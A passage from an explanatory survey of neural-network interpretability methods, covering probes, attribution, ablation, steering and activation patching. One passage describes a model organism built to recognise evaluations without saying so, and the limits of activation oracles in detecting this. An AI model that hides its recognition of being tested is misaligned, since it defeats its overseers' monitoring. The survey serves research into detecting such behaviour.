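The control also has to match the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success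 rate there but destroys any other pattern. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. (The scale is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance.)

### Charging the probe for its effort

Voita and Titov wanted a measure that would not depend so much on the size of the probe. They imagine that Alice has the activation vectors and their tags, that Bob has only the vectors, and that Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. In the online version, she sends a small first block of tags without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags:

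length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ qᵢ(tags in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible tags, and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If tags depend on activations in a simple way, a probe trained on a small part of the data predicts the rest well, so the later blocks take few bits to encode. Memorising a tag for each word takes much more data, so the message stays long even if the final probe is accurate.

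They returned to ELMo with the two-hidden-layer version of Hewitt and Liang's probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 per cent against 93.7), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real tags took 173. At the first contextual layer, the figures were 515 and 96 kilobits. Accuracy on the embeddings was higher for random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but their description length was never shorter. A second method, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results.

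The measure also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones, the accuracy of a probe for parts of speech fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the message grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

A short message shows that a property is easy to extract, but not that the network itself extracts it. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues, which found that the easier a property was to extract by this measure, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it. Description length is therefore better evidence of use than accuracy is, though still indirect.

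### Subtracting what a simpler source already reveals

Researchers often measure what a layer adds by subtracting the score of a probe trained on word embeddings from the score of a probe trained on the layer. This can badly underestimate the layer's contribution. Suppose the word alone determines the tag for 90 words in 100, and the layer encodes the tag only for the other ten. The layer's probe will score much lower than the embedding probe, so the difference will be negative, even though the layer encodes exactly the tags that the embeddings lack.

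Hewitt and colleagues instead propose conditional probing, which uses two probes. One gets both the embedding and the layer's activations, and the other gets the embedding with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their scores measures what the layer adds. In the example, the first probe could get all 100 words right.

For ELMo, the ordinary subtraction gives 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost mainly information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with twelve contextual layers, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that was not in the embeddings persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

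### Removing what the probe found

None of these methods tests whether the network uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by deleting the property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from every activation vector, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common tag. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

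Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly. The table gives the results for its final layer, where each vector has 768 entries.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
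| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes for phrase boundaries scored far above the roughly 59 per cent that a constant guess would get, yet removing the boundary information did not harm word prediction. Coarse parts of speech were only somewhat easier to decode, but removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property harmed word prediction, though six is too few to measure a correlation well.

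"Amnesic Probing" concludes that BERT uses grammatical relations, parts of speech and named entities to predict words. The evidence is good for parts of speech, because removing the directions that encode them damaged BERT's predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak. Removing them took out 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as destructive.

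Elazar and colleagues note that, despite the result for phrase boundaries, BERT may use them at an earlier layer and no longer need them at the last. The table also covers words that BERT can see, whereas BERT was trained to fill in hidden words. For hidden words, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 57.3, so BERT may make a little use of phrase boundaries there. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, and a nonlinear probe might still recover the rest.

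### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case in the probing literature uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from lists of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, with no other information about the board, the discs or the rules.

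On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin on C5, and its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent at every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent on a random network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with more than 25 per cent on a random network. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

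Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a powerful probe could produce such a result by itself, by decoding the list of moves from the activations, learning the rules of Othello from its own training data, and computing the board. The random network counts against this explanation, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the probe did badly on them. But a trained network might keep the moves in a form that is easier to decode.

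Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the activations. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit at each later layer, since those layers would otherwise also draw on earlier, unedited activations. If the network uses this state to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, its predictions had an average of 0.12 errors relative to the edited board's legal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

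### "Black" or "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, whereas linear probes for black and white reached about 75 per cent.

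A little algebra shows how both results can hold. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let s be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour c, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × s

Suppose that the activations contain m and s along separate directions. A linear probe can add multiples of m and s, but it can't multiply them to get c. If all four combinations of m and s are equally common, neither is correlated with c, so the probe can do no better than chance at telling black from white. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53 per cent of the total. Getting all of those right and half of the others would give an accuracy of about 76 per cent, close to what the linear probes achieved. The nonlinear probes succeeded because a hidden layer is enough to compute the product.

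Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board much more simply, by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, as one would expect if the network tracks whose disc is whose.

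The earlier interventions worked even though Li and colleagues used black and white, because on any single move, turning a black disc white is the same edit as switching it between "mine" and "yours". The interventions therefore showed that the network uses the board state, but not which of the two descriptions fits the network better. Deciding that requires comparing moves. A fixed direction for "mine" means the same thing throughout the game. If someone labelled it "black", the label would be right when black was to move and wrong when white was, so the direction would look like a poor detector of black discs, with a specificity of about 0.5.

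A researcher who chooses one property to probe for can therefore miss the one the network represents. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might reasonably have reported that the network had no model of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem like the obvious categories to anyone looking at the board. They also doubt that there is always a plain fact about which category is right. For example, a network that computes gravity might have a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron can be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

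*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with a baseline, the accuracy one could get from knowing who placed each disc while ignoring every flip. The linear probe for black and white scores 74.5 per cent, which is below the baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scores 98.6 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Since flips are the difficult part of tracking the board, this comparison is better evidence of a board model than raw accuracy.

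The board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still changed the predictions there as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. They suggest that the network has several ways to find a legal move, some of which don't need the whole board. The basic finding seems to extend beyond one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found linear board representations in a network with one layer and one attention head.

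### Readers that answer in sentences

A tool that can accept any question about activations would help if the main danger is asking the wrong question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) builds on LatentQA, in which a language model receives activations and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. The researcher inserts activations from the original model at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and adds a question.

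*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training data as having three parts: conversations about activations, yes/no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the text just before or after the tokens that produced the activations. The prediction task needs no human annotation, so it can cover a wide variety of text.

The exercise also teaches the oracle to recover text from activations, which can make its answers misleading. Suppose a researcher takes activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and asks which city they represent. The oracle may recover the words "Eiffel Tower" and answer "Paris" from its own knowledge. The answer would be the same whether or not the original model had connected the tower with Paris. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this a text-inversion confound. Strong probes have long raised the same worry,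 but it is more serious here because the oracle has the knowledge of a whole language model.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared earlier readers of this kind with a model that was given the original text but no activations. On some of the tasks then in use, the activations seemed to add nothing. Success on such a task can't show that a reader provides any information about the model beyond what was in the model's input.

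A better test uses a model that has learned something the oracle hasn't. If further training had taught the original model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an oracle that relied on its own training would still answer "Paris". It could get "Rome" only from the activations. *Activation Oracles* includes tests of this kind. Its oracles have to report information that a model learned through fine-tuning and that the text doesn't state, although they were never trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

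The information bound still applies to an oracle. If an oracle gives probabilities for a balanced yes/no question that is always worded the same way, and its loss is 0.3 bits, then the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the answer. This holds whatever the oracle learned in training, because only the activations differ from one case to the next. But what it learned does undermine the inference from the information in the activations to their content. An oracle can also miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore no better evidence that the concept is absent than a failed probe is.

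These problems matter most when people use oracles to find out what a model's output doesn't reveal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model built to recognise tests without mentioning it. The researchers give an oracle activations from three depths of the model and ask, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They also reverse the two options and average the results, in case the oracle tends to choose the last one. This corrects for word order but not for text inversion, where the oracle recovers the prompt's wording from the activations. If the prompt obviously came from a test, the oracle could then answer "evaluation" even if the model had not recognised the test.

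## What attribution and intervention show about a unit

A probe or an activation oracle can recover information that the network never uses, so researchers have to trace or alter the network's computation to find out what a unit does. Suppose the unit labelled "horse" is strongly active on a photograph of a rider, and the classifier outputs "horse". Researchers can ask whether the animal, the saddle or some other part of the photograph activated the unit. They can also ask how the unit affected the output, and whether the classifier would have given the same answer without it.

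Attribution scores, which come from the network's gradients, bear on both questions. Intervention addresses the second more directly.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let F(x) be the number to explain and x₁, x₂ and so on the numbers it depends on. If F is the unit's activation and the x's are pixels, attribution scores parts of the input. If F is the classifier's score for "horse" and the x's are activations in a middle layer, attribution scores units. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes as xᵢ changes. Multiplying it by the value of xᵢ gives the simplest attribution, gradient times activation (or gradient times input, if the x's are pixels):

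attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If F is a weighted sum of the x's, these scores add up to F. They can be badly wrong if F levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although setting x to 0 would reduce F from 1 to 0.

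Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of the input, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, which multiplied by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

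The scores depend on the baseline. For example, F(a, b) = ab equals 6 at a = 2 and b = 3. On the path from a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient for a equals b, which averages 1.5, so a's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for b equals a, which averages 1, so b's score is 3 × 1 = 3. On the path from a baseline of (2, 0), a never changes, so its score is 0. The gradient for b is 2 throughout, so b's score is 3 × 2 = 6.

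Both results are correct. The first shares out the credit for a change in which a and b both appear, and the second starts with a already present. If a unit multiplies evidence of an animal by evidence of a saddle, then the saddle's score depends on whether the baseline picture already contains the animal. (Gradient times activation gives 6 to each, which adds up to twice the output.)

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a near-zero output and carries no signal of its own. They also defend the straight path by showing that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every proof of this kind fixes the class of methods in advance. Averaging over several paths can give a different answer. For F = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients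 gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

### Heat maps from random networks

People usually display attributions as a heat map over the image and judge by eye whether it makes sense. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed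 almost the same even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of weights had been randomised, but so many scores changed sign that the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero. The outline probably remained because the method multiplies by the input. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, so the picture stays visible in the map. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Integrated gradients again produced maps that someone could easily have mistaken for real explanations.

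A heat map that traces the outline of a horse is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to horses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the tests also depend heavily on the data. If a photograph contains one object, a sensible map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. The paper used images that each contained a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. The maps highlighted the object each network was trained to identify and differed visibly from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation passed, so its failure in the original test doesn't show that its maps are always independent of the network.

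### What a score cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a high attribution can completely fail to show that changing the input would change the output, although people often interpret it that way. With a single input, completeness fixes the attribution at F(x) − F(x′), whatever values F takes between x′ and x. If the difference is 1, F may have climbed steadily from 0 and still be rising at x, or it may have climbed to 2 and be falling at x.

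The theorem extends this to many inputs, and to every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if F is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as it does for ordinary neural networks, and that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood of x. Under these assumptions, for any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, there are two models that have the same attribution but differ in which behaviour they show. In the worst case, no rule for interpreting the scores can detect a behaviour more often than it raises a false alarm.

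Trained networks might avoid these worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used attributions to predict whether raising one feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They got the true answers by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tables of numerical data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. However, a "feature" in the image experiments was a single pixel, so the result is weak evidence about attributions added up over a region the size of a saddle.

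Attribution is exact for linear models, and a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. Integrated gradients also gives a valid account of the difference from a stated baseline, but that account should not be read as a prediction of what other changes would do. Attribution can also suggest what to study more closely. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that classified questions by the type of answer required, and found that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Changing the word can confirm such a suspicion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly in this way, though it can take many runs. In their example, testing whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent with no false alarms, even assuming that the output changes no faster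 than the input.

### Attribution graphs

The same formulas apply to internal units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends integrated gradients to neurons. For an SAE latent with activation zⱼ and direction dⱼ, gradient times activation becomes

attributionⱼ = zⱼ × (dⱼ · ∇F)

where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. A single backward pass through the network provides ∇F, and with it the scores of all the latents in that layer.

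In 2025 researchers at Anthropic combined many such scores into attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on a single prompt. They first trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of a multi-layer perceptron from its input. Replacing the perceptrons with transcoders gives a replacement model made largely of latents. They then fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. They did the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream, and added error terms to make up for what the transcoders missed. Before its nonlinear step, each latent then receives a plain sum:

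input to latent j = Σ (activation of latent i × weight from i to j) + tokens + errors + constant

Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph. Because the sum is linear, gradient times activation is exact for it, and the problem of functions that level off doesn't arise. In the best-known example, researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arrows in the graph ran from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and from those and latents for capitals to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with activations for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

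This final intervention matters because the graph exactly describes only the replacement model. The transcoders may compute the same output as the original perceptrons in a different way. A graph with fixed attention patterns also can't explain why the model attended to the tokens it did. The labels on the graph are based on each latent's top examples, so a latent labelled "Texas" may respond to something else. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

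### Ablation and compensation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a unit's activation to a fixed value, usually zero or its average over a data set. If ablating a unit lowers the score for "horse" from 9 to 2, the unit made a difference of 7 on that image, given everything else in the network. The effects of ablating units separately need not add up to the effect of ablating them together. If F = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, setting either a or b to zero lowers F by 6, and so does setting both to zero.

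The effect of an ablation also depends on the value the unit is set to. Zero is a normal value for an SAE latent, which is inactive on most inputs. But if a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never otherwise receive, and their response may have nothing to do with the neuron's content. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore measures how far each choice of value pushes the network outside its normal range.

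A unit may be important even if removing it has little effect, because other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model as it recalled facts, another attention layer increased its effect on the answer. The paper raises the question of which of the two layers is then responsible for the answer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and found compensation in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

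They identify two of the mechanisms. One is normalisation. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size before the final step, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, the remaining contributions count for more. The other is a small set of neurons that normally counteract part of a head's contribution and do so less once the head is removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of the apparent repair after an ablation comes from units that were already opposing the ablated unit and stop when it is removed. Suppose unit A adds 5 to the correct answer. In one network, unit B adds nothing while A is active and 4 when A is missing, so removing A lowers the total from 5 to 4. In another, B subtracts 4 while A is active and nothing when A is missing, so removing A lowers the total from 1 to 0. In both networks, the total drops by 1 and B's contribution rises by 4. Only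 B's contribution before the ablation shows whether B is a backup for A or opposes it.

The paper tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found backup heads for this task. In the new tests, seven heads followed the predicted relation between dose and response, and all seven were counterweights in the intact model. The tests covered only one well-studied task, so they don't rule out genuine backups elsewhere. Whether the heads are backups or counterweights, someone who saw only the small drop would underestimate A.

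### Steering and activation patching

Steering adds activity instead of removing it. The researcher picks a direction d and a strength α, and replaces the activations h with

h + αd

In 2024 Anthropic held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that later layers connect the latent's direction with the bridge. But those layers never normally receive such a strong signal, so the latent's role at ordinary strengths could be much smaller. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which steering along a direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour, even though a linear probe using the same direction was accurate.

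They also warn against inferring the effect on one prompt from an average over many. Steering may raise the refusal rate across a test set without making the model refuse a particular harmful request. Researchers can check this by rerunning that request with steering applied, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment.

Activation patching avoids unnatural strengths by copying the new value from the model's run on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves one component's activation from a run on the first prompt, then replaces that component's activation with the saved one during a run on the second. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries something that affects the answer.

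The saved activation might encode the Eiffel Tower, France, Paris, or just the tendency to say "Paris" next, since the two prompts differ in more than the city. Each would give the same result. To narrow this down, the researcher can patch from inputs that distinguish these possibilities, such as a prompt about the Louvre, or ask the model a different question, such as which language people speak there.

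### Labels from a unit's effects

A researcher can also label a unit by what it does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares two such methods with labeling from top examples. VocabProj multiplies a unit's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each word. A language model then writes a label from the highest-scoring words. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model being studied on any text, but it ignores what the layers between the unit and the output do with the unit. TokenChange includes those layers by amplifying the unit while the model runs and recording which words become more likely.

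Output-based labels can help researchers find inputs that activate seemingly dead units. For one SAE latent that researchers had listed as dead, VocabProj produced a label about gaming, players and game mechanics, which they used to find input that activated the latent.

In other units, the two kinds of label may differ and both be accurate. For example, a unit can activate on saddles and make the word "horse" more likely, so "riding equipment" describes its input and "horse" describes its effect. Paulo and colleagues' latent for reputation words, whose activating inputs had little in common, is a more extreme case. One prompt in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the labelling model both kinds of evidence, with an instruction to state the input and the output separately if they are unrelated. The resulting description is fuller, but it doesn't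 settle whether the unit's content is its input, its effect, or neither.

### Vision latents on a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labeled units in vision models by their effects. They used Gemma 3 and InternVL3, in which a vision encoder turns an image into activations and a language model answers questions about the image. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the encoders. To label a latent, they gave the model a plain white image and added the latent's direction to the encoder's activations at every position. Then they asked the language model what it saw and used its answer as the label.

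To score a label, they generated images of what it describes and checked whether these activated the latent more strongly than random photographs did. The table covers latents from the encoders' middle layers and gives the probability that a generated image activates the latent more strongly than a random photograph does, where 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
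| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images, with heat maps of the latent's activity | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Labels made from steering alone scored worst, though much better than labels made by adding random vectors of the same length. The comparison favours labels made from the top images, because the score measures what activates the latent, while the steering labels are based on the latent's effects. The paper's other scores also measure how well a label fits the latent's activations, and none of them tests whether the label predicts the latent's effects.

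The combined labels did best, so steering seems to add information about what activates a latent. One reason may be that steering separates a property from its usual surroundings. For one latent, the label from the top images described a bird perched on a branch, while the steering label described a dense tangle of branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents where the two kinds of label differed most in how well they matched the active regions of the images. For Gemma 3, 125 of these had a steering label about the background and a top-image label about an animal. The paper gives this as 47.7 per cent, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7 per cent. The share among all latents is probably much smaller, since these 300 were chosen for having the largest differences.

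A simpler remedy, blacking out the inactive parts of the top images, removed most of these cases and left only 23 latents with an animal label in place of a background one. Combining steering with the heat maps lowered the number only from 125 to 116.

The labels also depend on the language model that writes them. On the same Gemma 3 encoder, label quality improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 12 billion and then 27 billion parameters. Since the latents didn't change, a poor label may only show that a small language model couldn't describe the effect.

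### The subspace illusion

Instead of patching a whole component, researchers often patch a single direction v. They change the activation only as far as the two inputs differ along v:

patched h_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction v by gradient descent, adjusting it until patching it changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues show that v can pass this test even if the component plays no part in the behaviour, so passing does not establish that v carries the property that differs between the inputs.

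A component with two activations is enough to show the problem. Suppose the activations are (2, 0) on input A and (−2, 0) on input B, and the output equals the second activation. Patching the whole component from A into B gives (2, 0), so the output stays at 0. Patching only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives a different result. The activations on A and B differ by 2√2 in this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2) to (−2, 0) and gives (0, 2). The output rises from 0 to 2, although the second activation is 0 on both inputs. This happens because the diagonal overlaps both the first direction, where the inputs differ, and the second, which affects the output.

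Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in multi-layer perceptrons. Such a block usually has about four times as many hidden activations as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect on its output. In the task about Mary and John, DAS found a direction in one of these blocks that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier analysis had found that the block contributed almost nothing. DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model used that one.

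They apply the same argument to editing facts stored in a model's weights. Patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights, and such an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain the earlier finding that editing a fact works about equally well in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

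Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some force, because nearly every direction in a hidden layer includes a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part proves little. If the activations had been (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the diagonal would have included the same ignored part, but the output would really have depended on a difference between the inputs. Removing the ignored part and patching again would distinguish the two cases, because the effect would survive with these activations but vanish in the original example.

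Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check: comparing the direction's effect with that of the whole state that contains it. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole when the changes are small enough for the output to respond linearly. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. In the first example, the other diagonal has an effect of −2, which cancels the 2, so the whole state has no effect.

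Such excesses are common in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch has produced the intended answer. They patched the model's last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On a movie-review task, a direction trained with cross-entropy changed the output of one small model three times as much as replacing the input did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

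Even when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole, the network may still use that direction. If the counterweights in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are typical, networks contain real parts that oppose each other, and patching one side of such a pair would also have a larger effect than patching the whole. Makelov and colleagues consider this reading of their results implausible, because nearly every perceptron block between two communicating components would have to contain a pair that cancels exactly. One can test a particular case by looking for ordinary inputs on which the supposedly dormant direction varies by itself and the output changes with it.

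## Testing a label on inputs that differ in one respect

Attribution and intervention show how a unit's activation affects the rest of the network. To find out which property of the input produces that activation, researchers can change the input instead. If a unit represents horses, erasing the horse from a photograph should lower the unit's activation, while changing the grass, the light or the rider's coat should make little difference.

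Two inputs that differ in one property and agree in the rest form a counterfactual pair. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, describe each input by a list of values z₁, z₂ and so on, for properties such as the number of objects and their colour. Inputs z and z′ are a counterfactual pair for property i if

zᵢ = a, zᵢ′ = b, and zⱼ = zⱼ′ for every other property j

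where a and b are different values, such as two objects and three. The effect of a property on a unit is the mean change in activation over many such pairs:

effect of the horse = average of (activation with the horse − activation without it)

The label "horse" passes if this effect is large and the effects of other properties are close to zero. Someone who sorts existing photographs can compare only the properties that people have marked in them. A good edit keeps the whole background the same, including details that nobody has marked.

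The label determines which effects should be close to zero. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a unit for a grammatical contrast should track that contrast across different words, whereas a unit for a particular word need not stay active when the word changes. For example, replacing "walked" with "cooked" should leave a unit for the past tense active but switch off a unit for the word "walked".

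### A "horse" unit that mostly follows grass

Suppose a unit labelled "horse" has these average activations on four kinds of picture:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| No horse | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Removing the horse lowers the activation by 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.7 on grass and from 0.3 to 0.1 elsewhere. Removing the grass lowers it by 0.6 whether or not there is a horse, so the unit responds three times as strongly to grass as to horses.

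Ordinary photographs can hide this. If 95 per cent of the horse pictures and 5 per cent of the others show grass, the averages are

horse pictures: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

other pictures: 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13

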